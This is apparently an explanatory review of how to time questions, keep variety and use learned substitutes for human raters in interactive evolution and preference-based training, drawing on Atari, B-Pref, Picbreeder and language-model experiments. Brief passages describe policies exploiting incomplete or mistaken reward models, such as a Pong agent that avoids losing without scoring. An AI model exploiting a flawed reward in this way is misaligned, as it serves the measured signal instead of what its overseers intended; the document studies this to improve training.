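After the question, the recommended design has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.78, so the question is worth 0.08. If another test would use the same resources but is expected to add only 0.05, the program should ask the question. If X would remain the best choice after either answer, the question is worth nothing, however much the program would learn about the user.

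In the experiments, the budget covered 30 tests and questions in total. Ungredda and Branke had expected that asking questions at regular intervals would work better than asking them towards the end, because the search could use the answers earlier. It helped only slightly, and choosing good pairs to ask about made a clearer difference. The best number of questions depended on the problem: about four were enough when the good solutions were all similar, but more were needed when they differed widely.

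The adaptive method generally did as well as or better than the fixed schedules, even when those used their best number of questions. Nobody would know that number in advance, which is the main argument for letting the program decide when to ask. But these were small problems, with two objectives and two adjustable settings, and the simulated rater never made a mistake.

### A schedule that asks most questions early

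Preference-based training needs raters' answers before the candidates are good, because the policy cannot learn without a reward model. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues therefore collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. They trained the reward model on these for 200 passes before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk that a useless reward model would teach the policy bad behavior it could not unlearn.

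After that, the rate of questions fell as training went on. After T frames of training, it was roughly proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million).

The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a third after 10 million. The total number of questions asked after T frames is the sum of this rate over those frames, which is proportional to ln(1 + T/5 million). For a run of 50 million frames with 5,000 comparisons after the initial 500, the schedule is as follows.

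| Part of the run | Comparisons under this schedule | Comparisons if evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 1,445 (29%) | 500 (10%) |
| First half | 3,736 (75%) | 2,500 (50%) |
| Last tenth | 199 (4%) | 500 (10%) |

These figures are for a rate that falls smoothly. In the experiments it dropped once every 5 million frames, which raises the share in the first tenth to about 34% and the share in the first half to about 78%. The paper gives the length of its runs in timesteps (50 million), not frames. If each timestep covers four frames, as the game settings suggest, a smooth schedule would put 43% of the later comparisons in the first tenth and 82% in the first half.

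The schedule was a compromise because Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start but also had to keep updating it as the policy reached new situations. On the simulated robots, they collected even more of the comparisons early, with a quarter of the total coming before training.

Human contractors followed the schedule only approximately, because they worked at uneven rates. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often no better than a set of simulated answers 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues offered three possible reasons, whose effects their results do not separate: mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and the uneven timing, which can concentrate the comparisons on a narrow part of the game.

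In one experiment, all the questions came at the beginning. A simulated rater answered them from the true reward, and the reward model received no new comparisons after that. The resulting policies performed poorly. In the game of Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the trained policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

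The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. A plausible explanation is that an untrained Pong player loses many points and rarely scores, so early clips give plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little evidence about the value of winning a point. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover but kept maximising the incomplete reward. Since the simulated rater made no mistakes, fixing this required comparisons of the later behaviour rather than better answers to the same questions.

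### Comparing schedules on a shared benchmark

The early-only test shows that it matters whether questions continue, but it doesn't show how to spread them over the run. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of spreading them. B-Pref is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing methods of preference-based training. It has two walking tasks for simulated robots and two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. On the walking tasks, a method's result is the true reward it earns divided by what ordinary reinforcement learning earns when given the true reward directly. On the arm tasks, it is the success rate.

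The benchmark includes one simulated rater that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and five that each depart from it in one way:

- One answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes more mistakes on close pairs.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the question.
- One skips a pair if neither clip contains enough of the desired behaviour.
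- One declares a tie if the clips are about equally good.
- One pays more attention to the end of a clip. Each step counts 10% less than the step after it, so a reward ten steps before the end has only 35% of the weight of a reward at the end.

Researchers can combine these departures, but Lee and colleagues tested them one at a time to isolate their effects. Wrong answers often damaged performance.

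Lee and colleagues compared three schedules using the perfect rater and a training method called PEBBLE. The uniform schedule asked the same number of questions at every session. The decreasing schedule started with twice as many and then reduced the number, while the increasing schedule started with half as many and then raised it. The total was the same for all three. Over ten runs of each, neither changing schedule brought a big gain over the uniform one in most of the tasks. Lee and colleagues judged the changing schedules less effective overall and suggested that future work try schedules that adapt to the training.

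This fits the result on Pong, because questions continued during training under all three schedules. The differences between the schedules were also fairly small. In the Atari schedule, questions were about 11 times as frequent at the beginning as at the end.

PEBBLE has two features that may make timing less important. Before the first question, it trains the policy to behave in as many different ways as possible, so the first clips give a rater more to judge than clips from an untrained policy. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all the behaviour it has stored, so a late answer can still change what the policy learns from early experience. The even result may not hold for methods without these features, or for raters who make mistakes.

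### Questions about behaviour the policy has abandoned

A program can also ask for ratings at the right time but show the rater outdated behaviour. PEBBLE stores the policy's past behaviour and can draw clips from any part of it. Suppose a policy has completed 1,000 episodes and the program picks clips at random from all of them. Only 1% of clips would come from the last ten episodes, and only one pair in 10,000 would have both clips from those episodes, so the rater would spend nearly all their time on things the policy no longer does.

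*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem first in a simple navigation task, where an agent had to cross a ten-by-ten square and reach a goal as quickly as possible. The researchers recorded where the current policy went and which clips the program selected for comparison. Two standard methods, choosing clips at random and choosing pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed, typically selected clips from places the current policy did not visit. Answers about those clips could improve the reward model overall but did little to help the policy with its next steps. Selecting only recent clips led to much better performance.

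Hu and colleagues then built this idea into a method that asks about the latest behaviour, usually the ten most recent episodes. The method also makes half of the experience used to train the policy recent, and it cuts each compared clip into several shorter ones to get more training data. It outperformed PEBBLE on six movement tasks and also did well on three robot-arm tasks. When they added the changes one by one, asking about recent behaviour helped by itself, but it worked best together with training on recent experience.

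Hu and colleagues found that performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of past behaviour. They were testing the objection that a rater who sees only recent behaviour may never learn of something better that the policy did earlier. They argue that old clips contain high-reward behaviour only by chance, so when answers are scarce it is better to ask about what the policy is doing now.

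Wu and Sun make a somewhat different case, for comparing the latest policy with an older one, but one clip in every pair still shows current behaviour.

The mismatch appears in methods that reuse old experience to save computing time. It does not arise when a user of interactive evolution rates the current generation, or in the method of Christiano and colleagues, which takes its clips from the policy's latest behaviour. Asking about the candidates that the search is about to build on is one part of the evolutionary schedule that carries over well.

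Asking only about current behaviour can leave the reward model wrong about everything else, so people have to keep answering questions if the policy starts to behave in new ways. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions. On some complex tasks, the policy stopped improving after the questions ended partway through training. When questions continued throughout the run, the policy often learned faster than one trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward gave better guidance about actions whose benefits come only later.

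### Fixed or fresh comparisons for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale. They can collect all their comparisons from one version of a model and then train on that fixed set (offline training), or they can keep collecting comparisons of new answers as the model changes (online training). Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared these approaches at Google DeepMind on Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. They tested four methods:

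- The offline method collects all the comparisons from the starting model, then trains a reward model, then trains the language model.
- The periodic method collects 25,600 comparisons, trains both models, and uses the improved language model to produce answers for the next round. Each round starts both models afresh and trains them on all the comparisons so far. It resembles the weekly rounds of rating that some AI companies have used.
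- The online method updates both models after every 64 comparisons.
- The fourth method is also online, but for each prompt it produces 16 answers and asks about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

The simulated rater was a reward model trained on real human judgements and based on a much larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It scored two answers, then chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. To measure progress, Asghari and colleagues used 1,000 prompts held out from training. For each prompt, the simulated rater estimated the probability that the trained model's answer would be preferred to the starting model's.

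All three methods that collected fresh comparisons did much better than the offline one. The fourth method did best, needing fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. This measured reduction of more than tenfold came from several changes together, so it does not isolate the effect of timing.

Frequent updates also made earlier online methods collapse after improving for a while. Stopping before the collapse or learning more slowly avoided it, but gave weaker results. In the method Asghari and colleagues used, the language model learns to make an answer more likely if the reward model gives it more than a 50% chance of beating another answer, and less likely otherwise. They added a small positive number to this training signal every time, which they call an "affirmative nudge". This kept training stable without slowing learning. Fresh comparisons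 can therefore be valuable, but a developer may have to adapt the training method to use them.

The paper's most striking figure is a thousandfold saving, with one million comparisons doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results, of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons and the constants a and b differ between methods. The formula assumes that each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a 100% win rate. They then extended both curves and compared how many comparisons each method would need to reach the same win rate.

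The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the extrapolation extends the best method's curve to five times the available data and the offline curve to 5,000 times. Small errors in the fit can therefore produce large errors in the estimated saving. If the offline method's true value of b were 20% higher than the estimate, and its win rate at 200,000 comparisons stayed the same, it would need about 240 million comparisons instead of a billion. The saving would then be 240-fold, which is still enormous but far enough from 1,000-fold to show that the larger figure is not a reliable measurement.

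The same simulated rater also made the comparisons used in training and graded the result. If it has a bias, such as a preference for long answers, a method that learns the bias faster will get a better grade. The simulated rater also responds immediately, whereas with human raters, training would have to wait for their judgments at each of more than 300 updates (20,000 comparisons at 64 per update) or continue without them. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues that also found a clear advantage for online methods, so this experiment is not the only evidence for that advantage, but its size with human raters is unknown.

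### Raters who never tire

The simulated raters in these experiments answer the last question as reliably as the first. On Li and colleagues' longest test problem, which runs for 2,000 generations, consulting the rater every 25 generations requires about 800 scores. That is twice the most Takagi considered possible in a session with a human user. Late questions also tend to be harder, because the remaining candidates are often close in quality. A person would therefore have to make the finest distinctions when tired, so simulations probably underestimate the disadvantage of leaving many questions until late in a long session.

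People also learn from answering questions. Simulated raters do not, with the partial exception of the one in Li and colleagues' search whose errors shrank over time. Its errors depended on the generation, not on how many solutions it had scored, so it would answer like an expert even if its first question came just before the end. A person first asked that late would be new to the candidates. Asking some questions early may therefore be worthwhile as practice, even if the search gains little from the answers, but none of these experiments could detect that benefit.

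Simulated raters also do not change their minds. Li and colleagues favor consulting people during a search partly because people come to understand the problem and can adjust their preferences as they see what is possible. Yet their simulated rater used the same weights throughout. The true rewards in the Atari and robot experiments and the model that judged Gemma's answers did not change either. These tests therefore leave out one of the main benefits that asking throughout a run might have.

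The choice of schedule could matter much more if raters change their minds. Suppose their preferences change halfway through the Atari run described above, and the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, as it did in the experiments. By the end of the run, 1,264 of those comparisons (42%) would reflect the new preferences if questions were concentrated at the beginning, compared with 2,500 (83%) if they were evenly spaced.

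## Experiments on variety: which candidates to show and keep

A rater can choose only among the candidates shown, so asking about near-identical ones achieves little, however well the program times the question. In the earlier example of picking the best of 20, quality varied as much as the rating errors did, and the top-rated candidate was 1.32 better than average. If quality varies half as much and the errors stay the same, the gain falls to 0.42, less than a third. The best candidate is then closer to the others, and rating errors more often give another candidate the top rating.

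Selection also reduces variety. Suppose a user picks five of 20 images in each round, and each new image is a mutated copy of one of the five. Even if the user picks at random, two new images have different parents only four times in five. After ten rounds, the chance that two images descend from different starting images is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the user has consistent taste, the other lines of descent will die out sooner. Mutation keeps adding small differences, but most of the large differences between the starting images are gone by the end of a session. A population of thousands would lose them far more slowly, but no user could look through thousands of images every round.

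### Rewarding difference

One remedy is novelty search, which has no target and selects whichever candidates differ most from the rest. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts, Kenneth Stanley got the idea by accident on Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website he co-created. He was breeding an image that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled the wheels of a car, and he soon bred a car from it.

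Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, describe how this works for a simulated robot in a maze. The program sums up each robot's behaviour as the place where it ends up. Its novelty score is the average distance from there to the k nearest end points of other robots:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.

With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours ended up 2, 3 and 4 metres away scores 3. A robot in a crowded corner, with neighbours at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, scores 0.2. The program can also store the most novel end points permanently, so later robots gain little by returning to them.

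The maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, and the only way through starts by moving away from the goal. A search that rewards closeness to the goal fills the dead ends with robots and discards those that move away. Novelty search did significantly better in such mazes.

The novelty score needs no human ratings, which is useful when ratings are scarce. But in a large space, a search for novelty alone can keep finding new behaviours that are worthless. Woolley and Stanley therefore let a person guide the search. The user picked promising behaviours and then asked for an ordinary new generation, a short novelty search, or a short optimisation towards the goal. In the mazes, this combination outperformed novelty search by a factor of three to four. It was also eight to ten times faster in elapsed time, even though the program had to wait for the user.

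Quality-diversity algorithms look for candidates that are both different and good. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive in the form of a grid:

1. Researchers choose a few features by which candidates can differ, such as the height and weight of a robot, and divide the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
2. The program creates some random candidates and puts each one in the cell that matches its features.
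3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the candidate there.
4. It measures the copy's features and quality. If the matching cell is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell is occupied, the better of the two candidates stays.

The program repeats the last two steps many times. A light robot that scores 0.4 can survive in its cell even if heavy robots score 0.9, whereas in an ordinary search the heavy robots would have replaced it. Its descendants may turn out better than any of the heavy robots.

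The grid also limits the damage from a mistaken rating, because a candidate with an undeserved high score can keep better ones out of its own cell only. But filling an archive of 2,500 cells takes far more scores than one person can give, so a program usually calculates the candidates' quality and people contribute in some other way.

### Sharing the work among users

Picbreeder was online from 2008 until about 2016. It kept variety by using many people and letting them build on each other's results. Each visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received 15 offspring. Visitors could publish images they liked, and anyone else could then "branch" from a published image, starting their own session with its offspring. Users published more than 10,000 images, according to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017).

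Branching lets an image evolve for longer than the 10 to 20 generations that Takagi gave as the limit for a session. One of the site's best-known images, a skull, took 74 generations, and a butterfly took 90. At 15 images a generation, the people who bred the skull looked at up to 1,110 images between them, about three times Takagi's upper limit for one person.

A published image also stayed available after its creator lost interest, so one user's taste could not end a line that somebody else might continue. The home page included the top-rated, most branched, and latest images, as well as a random selection that gave images with few admirers a chance of being seen.

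A separate small neural network drew each image. For every pixel, it took the pixel's position and distance from the centre and returned a colour. Mutations changed the strengths of the connections (the weights) and sometimes added neurons or connections, so images could become more complex over generations. The site had no overall goal, and users could change what they were aiming for, for example if an egg started to look like a teapot.

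### Breeding the skull on purpose

In 2011, Woolley and Stanley tested whether the same evolutionary algorithm could reproduce such images if it selected for them directly. They replaced the users' choices with a score for similarity to the finished image. All 20 automatic runs for the skull failed, each after 30,000 generations, and the algorithm also failed to reproduce the butterfly and other interesting images.

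Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the skull's ancestors did not look like a skull. A search that rewards resemblance discards them, just as the maze search discards robots that move away from the goal. The users kept these ancestors because they found them interesting for other reasons.

The researchers themselves call the interpretation of this result controversial. One problem is that nobody had set out to breed a skull. Users bred thousands of images, and the researchers then picked some of the best as targets. Finding something interesting is much easier than finding one particular interesting thing, so the experiment does not show that users would have done better than the program at reaching a target chosen in advance.

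The failure also depends on the algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that quality diversity does better at re-creating the images and that gradient descent does well. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Preference-based training also uses gradient descent, so the 2011 result is weak evidence that a policy trained towards a target will get stuck in the same way.

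### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argued in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that how people arrived at the Picbreeder skull matters even if gradient descent can draw the same picture, because the two methods produce networks that work differently inside. They converted the skull network into a standard layered form, made a copy with new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to give the same colour for every pixel, which produced a picture that looked the same.

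Because the network's only input is a position, the researchers could also draw each neuron's output across the whole image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or the mouth. The trained copy's neurons showed irregular patterns, and the left and right halves of the image matched only in the final output. When the researchers varied single weights of the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened or one eye closed. The same kind of change in the copy distorted the whole skull.

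Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The researchers suspect that large language models have the same problem, which would make it harder for them to learn new things without damaging what they have already learned.

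In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this last point on the Picbreeder images. They trained networks on only part of the skull, first to open the mouth and then to close it, for 30 cycles, and checked what happened to the rest of the face. The Picbreeder network kept the face intact, while the conventionally trained one gradually ruined it. But when they trained the networks to paint an X on one side, both forgot a great deal. The advantage therefore holds only for changes that fit the network's existing structure.

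There are several objections to drawing lessons from these pictures:

- The examples could be unrepresentative. Kumar and colleagues published all the single-weight variations so that readers can check, but they analysed only three images in depth.
- The order may be there in the trained copy but spread across groups of neurons, so that looking at single neurons misses it. Kumar and colleagues tried other ways of dividing up the activity and still found disorder.
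- The wiring could be the cause. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, retrained the other weights by gradient descent, and got partly symmetrical neurons. They also got more orderly networks by removing neurons that duplicated others, which in one case reduced 5,477 weights to 343.
- Gradient descent may just need a different target. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a penalty for activity patterns that a second network could not easily compress. The trained butterfly network became much more regular. In a separate test on modular division, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned the general rule in about a twelfth of the usual training steps.

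The last two results weaken the case that people's choices were essential. The original comparison changed several things at once: people did the selecting, there was no fixed target, and the networks started small and grew. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training, and they reason by analogy from small picture networks to language models.

### Letting a user steer an archive

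Picbreeder needed thousands of visitors. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis looked for a way to give a single user varied candidates while asking few questions. Their program designs floor plans for a flat with ten spaces, including any veranda or balcony. It stores the plans in a 64-by-64 grid, sorted by how compact the rooms are and how close the corners are to right angles.

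The user sees only four plans at a time, all taken from a window of nine by nine cells that covers about 2% of the grid. When the user picks one, the window moves to centre on it. The program then breeds from plans inside the window 10,000 times before it shows the next four. Over ten choices, the user looks at 40 plans while the program creates 100,000.

Sfikas and colleagues used 12 artificial users to test six ways of choosing the four plans. Taking plans from the corners of the window gave the most variety. Taking a typical plan from each of four clusters gave less variety but better plans, because the window moved more slowly and the program spent longer improving the same cells.

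They then compared the steered search with ordinary MAP-Elites after ten choices. Ordinary MAP-Elites filled more of the grid for all 12 users. But with the corner method, the average plan in the archive suited the user better for all 12, and the best plan suited the user better for nine and worse for one.

Four of the artificial users changed their taste after five choices, and two of them reversed it completely. Sfikas and colleagues describe one of these reversals, in which the user first wanted compact rooms and then the opposite. The change set the steered search back, but after five more choices it had nearly caught up with the unsteered search, and it eventually pulled ahead. The archive helps here because it still contains plans from earlier in the search.

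However, the artificial users cared only about compactness and right angles, the same two features that defined the grid. A real client might care about morning light in the kitchen, and then moving the window across the grid would help little. Sfikas and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when the user's taste matches the grid's features.

### Asking people what counts as different

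*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) addressed that weakness by learning the features from people's judgements. The rater sees three candidates and answers whether the second or the third is more similar to the first, rather than which candidate is better.

The program uses the answers to place every candidate on a map, usually with two dimensions, which then serves as the grid. The penalty for each answer is

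max(0, m + distance to the similar one − distance to the other one),

where m is a margin that the researchers choose. With a margin of 1, suppose the map puts the similar candidate at a distance of 2 and the other at 2.5. The penalty is 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, and training changes the map to reduce it. The penalty reaches zero when the other candidate is at least 1 further away than the similar one.

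In one experiment, the candidates were positions of a robot arm with ten joints, and variety meant reaching many different points. A simulated rater gave 1,000 judgements based on the true position of the arm's end. One version of the method collected all the judgements at the start, on random candidates. The main version collected a quarter at the start and another quarter at each of three later points, after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, and redrew the map each time.

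| How the search defined variety | Share of the true grid reached | Quality-diversity score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without human judgements | 63.2% | 53.0 |
| 1,000 judgements, all at the start | 62.7% | 54.5 |
| 1,000 judgements, spread over the first half | 77.3% | 72.5 |
| The true positions | 79.5% | 74.8 |

The quality-diversity score adds up the quality of the best candidate in every cell. Collecting all the judgements at the start was barely better than collecting none, because random early candidates give little information about the differences that matter later. Reward models trained only on early clips also did badly in the experiments on timing.

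When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the answers at random, the score hardly changed (72.4). With 20% reversed, it fell to 62.6, still higher than the score with correct answers given only at the start. The search reached 77.3% of the true grid at some point, but its final archive covered only 59.9%, because candidates that were actually different sometimes shared a cell on the learned map.

Ding and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, which creates images from text, using 100 simple requests such as a bear in a national park. They compared it with a simpler method that kept the 400 images that best matched the text. Both methods generated 2,000 images per request. For each request, 50 people then compared a set of images from each method without knowing which was which. These raters found the set from Ding's method more varied in 66.7% of cases, against 24.8% for the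 simpler method, and preferred it in 58.4%, against 31.9%.

During this search, a model trained on earlier human judgements, rather than a person, made all 10,000 similarity judgements, and another program scored how well each image matched the text. The similarity model also measured variety at the end, which favours the method it guided, so the human comparison is better evidence. One exception in that comparison was the prompt for an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Most people found the new images more varied, but more than half preferred the less varied set. Some said they liked images that focused on the content.

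### Variety in training on comparisons

Preference-based training has used variety when choosing what a robot demonstrates next, preparing a policy before the first question, and selecting pairs for comparison.

The 2011 method for training robots from rankings scored each possible demonstration by adding a bonus for difference, much like a novelty score, to its estimated value. A year later, Akrour and colleagues replaced the sum with a single quantity. They had noticed that the learned estimate assigned no value to situations the robot had never been in, because no ranking had covered them. The new quantity is an average over many possible versions of the expert's taste that fit the rankings so far. For each version, the calculation uses the value of the new behaviour or of the best earlier one, whichever is higher.

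Suppose the best behaviour so far is worth 0.60. A small variation of it is sure to be worth 0.62, so showing it has a value of 0.62. An unfamiliar behaviour is equally likely to be worth 0.20 or 0.90. Its average is 0.55, but the robot can go back to the old behaviour if the new one is worse, so showing it has a value of (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. Under this rule, the robot shows the unfamiliar behaviour because it might be better, with no separate reward for being different. Akrour and colleagues tested the rule with simulated experts and found it effective, but they did not compare it with the sum it replaced.

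To prepare a policy for the first questions, the method in *PEBBLE* (2021) trains it to make its entropy as high as possible. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its time over different situations:

H = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of time spent in each one. A robot that spends 97% of its time lying on its back and 1% in each of three other positions has an entropy of 0.17. Spending 25% in each position gives 1.39, the maximum for four. Once the questions begin, the policy trains on the learned reward and has no further reason to vary its behaviour.

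Using variety to select pairs has been less successful. Lee and colleagues, who built the B-Pref benchmark, compared several ways of choosing which pairs to ask about for a simulated four-legged robot. Each method started from a large random batch of pairs. Coverage-based selection chose pairs spread as widely as possible over the batch, while uncertainty-based selection chose those whose outcome the reward model predicted with the least confidence. Coverage-based selection did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Uncertainty-based selection did better than both.

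That was one task with simulated raters, and PEBBLE's preparation had already made the clips varied, which may have left little for coverage to add. Coverage may also have added little because clips can differ in many ways that do not affect the reward. A robot falling to the left and one falling to the right are far apart on most measures of movement, but comparing them does little to improve the reward model. Ding and colleagues' method avoids some of this problem by learning which differences people notice, although people may also notice differences they do not care about.

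Training still went better with the uncertain pairs, even though the simulated rater declared more ties on them when it could. This advantage could shrink with human raters, because pairs that are hard for the model to predict may also be hard for people to tell apart. Selecting uncertain pairs had also done worse than random selection on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks.

### One policy instead of an archive

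MAP-Elites finishes with hundreds or thousands of candidates, whereas preference-based training usually produces a single policy. That policy can still give varied output, since a language model can answer the same request in many ways, but training for the highest reward tends to reduce this variety. If one joke has a predicted reward of 1.0 and another 0.9, a policy that only maximises reward will always tell the first.

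Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The best policy under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives four jokes equally often, their rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and β is 0.1. After training, the first joke appears 73% of the time, the second 27%, and the other two almost never. If the program draws two answers at random for a rater to compare, they will be the same joke 60% of the time, compared with 25% before. So training makes its own later questions less useful.

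Raters can make this narrowing worse if they prefer typical text, which researchers have proposed as one reason language models become repetitive. Suppose the original model gives three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With equal rewards, training would leave these shares unchanged. But if raters add a small bonus for familiar wording, equal to 0.2 times the logarithm of the original probability, and β is 0.1, the formula cubes each original probability, and the shares become 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. Because raters share this bias, collecting more ratings would not remove it.

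Ding and colleagues say they went beyond RLHF because of this narrowing. In their view, RLHF usually aims at the average person's preference, even for tasks that call for varied answers. Aiming at the average does no harm when a question has one right answer, such as a sum or a date. It matters more for stories, pictures and plans, and for users whose taste is not average.

Adding randomness alone may not produce enough variety. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, Ding and colleagues also tried starting each image from random numbers far from those of the previous image. This raised the average difference between images only from 0.405 to 0.412, while their own method raised it to 0.517. Their method searches the image generator's inputs without retraining it, so a developer could use the same approach on a model whose training has already narrowed the range of its outputs.

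Variety among the raters can help too. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with AI models that can interpret images. Ten copies worked in parallel, choosing parents over 20 generations before publishing. The researchers had to set this length because the models otherwise published quickly and stopped. The resulting images looked less varied and less striking than the collection made by human users. On a measure of visual variety among the published images, the standard set-up scored 0.614, almost the same as choosing parents at random (0.612).

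Making a quarter of the models' actions random raised this to 0.638. Giving them 1,000 different personalities, described at the start of their instructions, raised it to 0.665. Showing them their previous ten steps lowered it to 0.512, although a longer memory might be expected to reduce repetition. The personalities did not reduce the measured quality of the images, but they led nondescript and noisy images to spread through the collection, which the scores did not reflect.

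## Experiments with learned substitutes for the rater

Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with learned substitutes, which are AI models that stand in for human raters. Researchers in interactive evolution built simpler ones in the 1990s because people tire after a few hundred ratings, and reward models serve the same purpose in preference-based training. A substitute can rate any number of candidates, but it makes mistakes, and a search for high predicted scores tends to find candidates it overrates. People therefore still have to check it from time to time.

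### Predicting a user's ratings

One system in Takagi's survey produced 200 candidates per generation. A predictor scored each one by its distance from candidates the user had already rated, and the user judged only the ten with the best predicted scores.

Even a mediocre predictor can help in this arrangement. Suppose quality is normally distributed among the 200 candidates, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten candidates picked at random average 0, and the ten best average 2.04. If predicted scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality, the ten on the screen average 1.02. The user does no extra work and gives a low rating to any bad candidate that reaches the screen.

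Distance is hard to measure well because a simple measure counts every gene equally. Takagi noted that the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression a face makes far more than the hair and nose do. Good predictions also don't always make the work less tiring. One system predicted scores well in simulation and used them to display candidates roughly in order of preference, so that users could compare neighbours, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue.

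In another system, a robot was learning to avoid obstacles, and the user shone a light on its sensors whenever it did something undesirable. The program built a model of the user from these signals, and the model then replaced the user for the rest of the evolution. This saves the most human time, but nobody is there to notice if the search starts to exploit a mistake in the model.

Predictors also have to account for users scoring candidates relative to others in the same generation. In *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, Wang and Takagi (2005) carried a few candidates over into the next generation so that the user rated them twice. If a candidate scores 3 in one generation and 2 in the next, the user's standard has probably risen by a point, so the program adds 1 to every score in the new generation. With several repeated candidates, it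 uses the average difference.

Wang and Takagi tested the correction on two mathematical functions, using a program that gave relative scores on a five-level scale. The search improved much faster with corrected scores than with uncorrected ones. Training the predictor on recent scores also worked better than using all past scores, although the difference was smaller with corrected scores. However, the errors in the corrections add up. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their total after nine corrections has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is large for a five-level scale.

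Asking for comparisons instead of scores avoids the problem of a rater being stricter on some days than on others. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varies a lot, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores in tests with simulated answers. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

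Some users cannot answer reliably. Sun, Gong and colleagues argued in *A New Surrogate-Assisted Interactive Genetic Algorithm With Weighted Semisupervised Learning* (2013) that a substitute for a human rater must handle uncertain ratings, such as a range instead of a single number.

A model of a new user's ratings may not be ready until the session is nearly over. *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue* (Takagi, 2008) proposes borrowing the model of whichever earlier user gave the most similar ratings. A preliminary test indicated that this would help with designing microscopic machines, where experts tend to agree, and with lighting a computer-generated scene, but not with designing logos, where taste varies too much. A single reward model for many users is also limited where their tastes vary too much.

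### When to return to the true evaluation

Engineers use substitutes for a different reason. Simulating the air flow around a turbine blade can take hours, so they train a network to predict the result and use its predictions in the evolutionary search. Yaochu Jin, a computer scientist, and his colleagues studied how often such a search must still run the simulation itself, a question they call evolution control, or model management.

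In the patent application *Approximate fitness functions*, Jin and Sendhoff (2002) trained a network on 600 samples from an earlier search on the Ackley function, a standard test with many shallow dips around one deepest point. With two variables, the deepest point is at (0, 0), but the network had a false one near (1, −4), and the search went to that point. Adding 150 random samples fixed this. With 12 variables, adding 450 random samples to 1,000 others did not fix the problem, even though the network fitted its training data well. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) likewise found that a search converges on the wrong solution if the model has false optima.

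One way to control the search is to choose individual candidates for true evaluation. Jin and Sendhoff tried this with 12 candidates per generation. When they chose at random, they had to evaluate at least nine of the 12 for the search to converge properly. Choosing the candidates with the best predicted scores worked much better. When they also retrained the network on the results, the search needed only two true evaluations per generation to produce accurate scores and about six to find a good solution.

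Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, compared four ways of choosing:

- Evaluate the candidates with the best predicted scores, and let the others compete on their predictions.
- Sort the candidates into clusters and evaluate the one nearest the centre of each.
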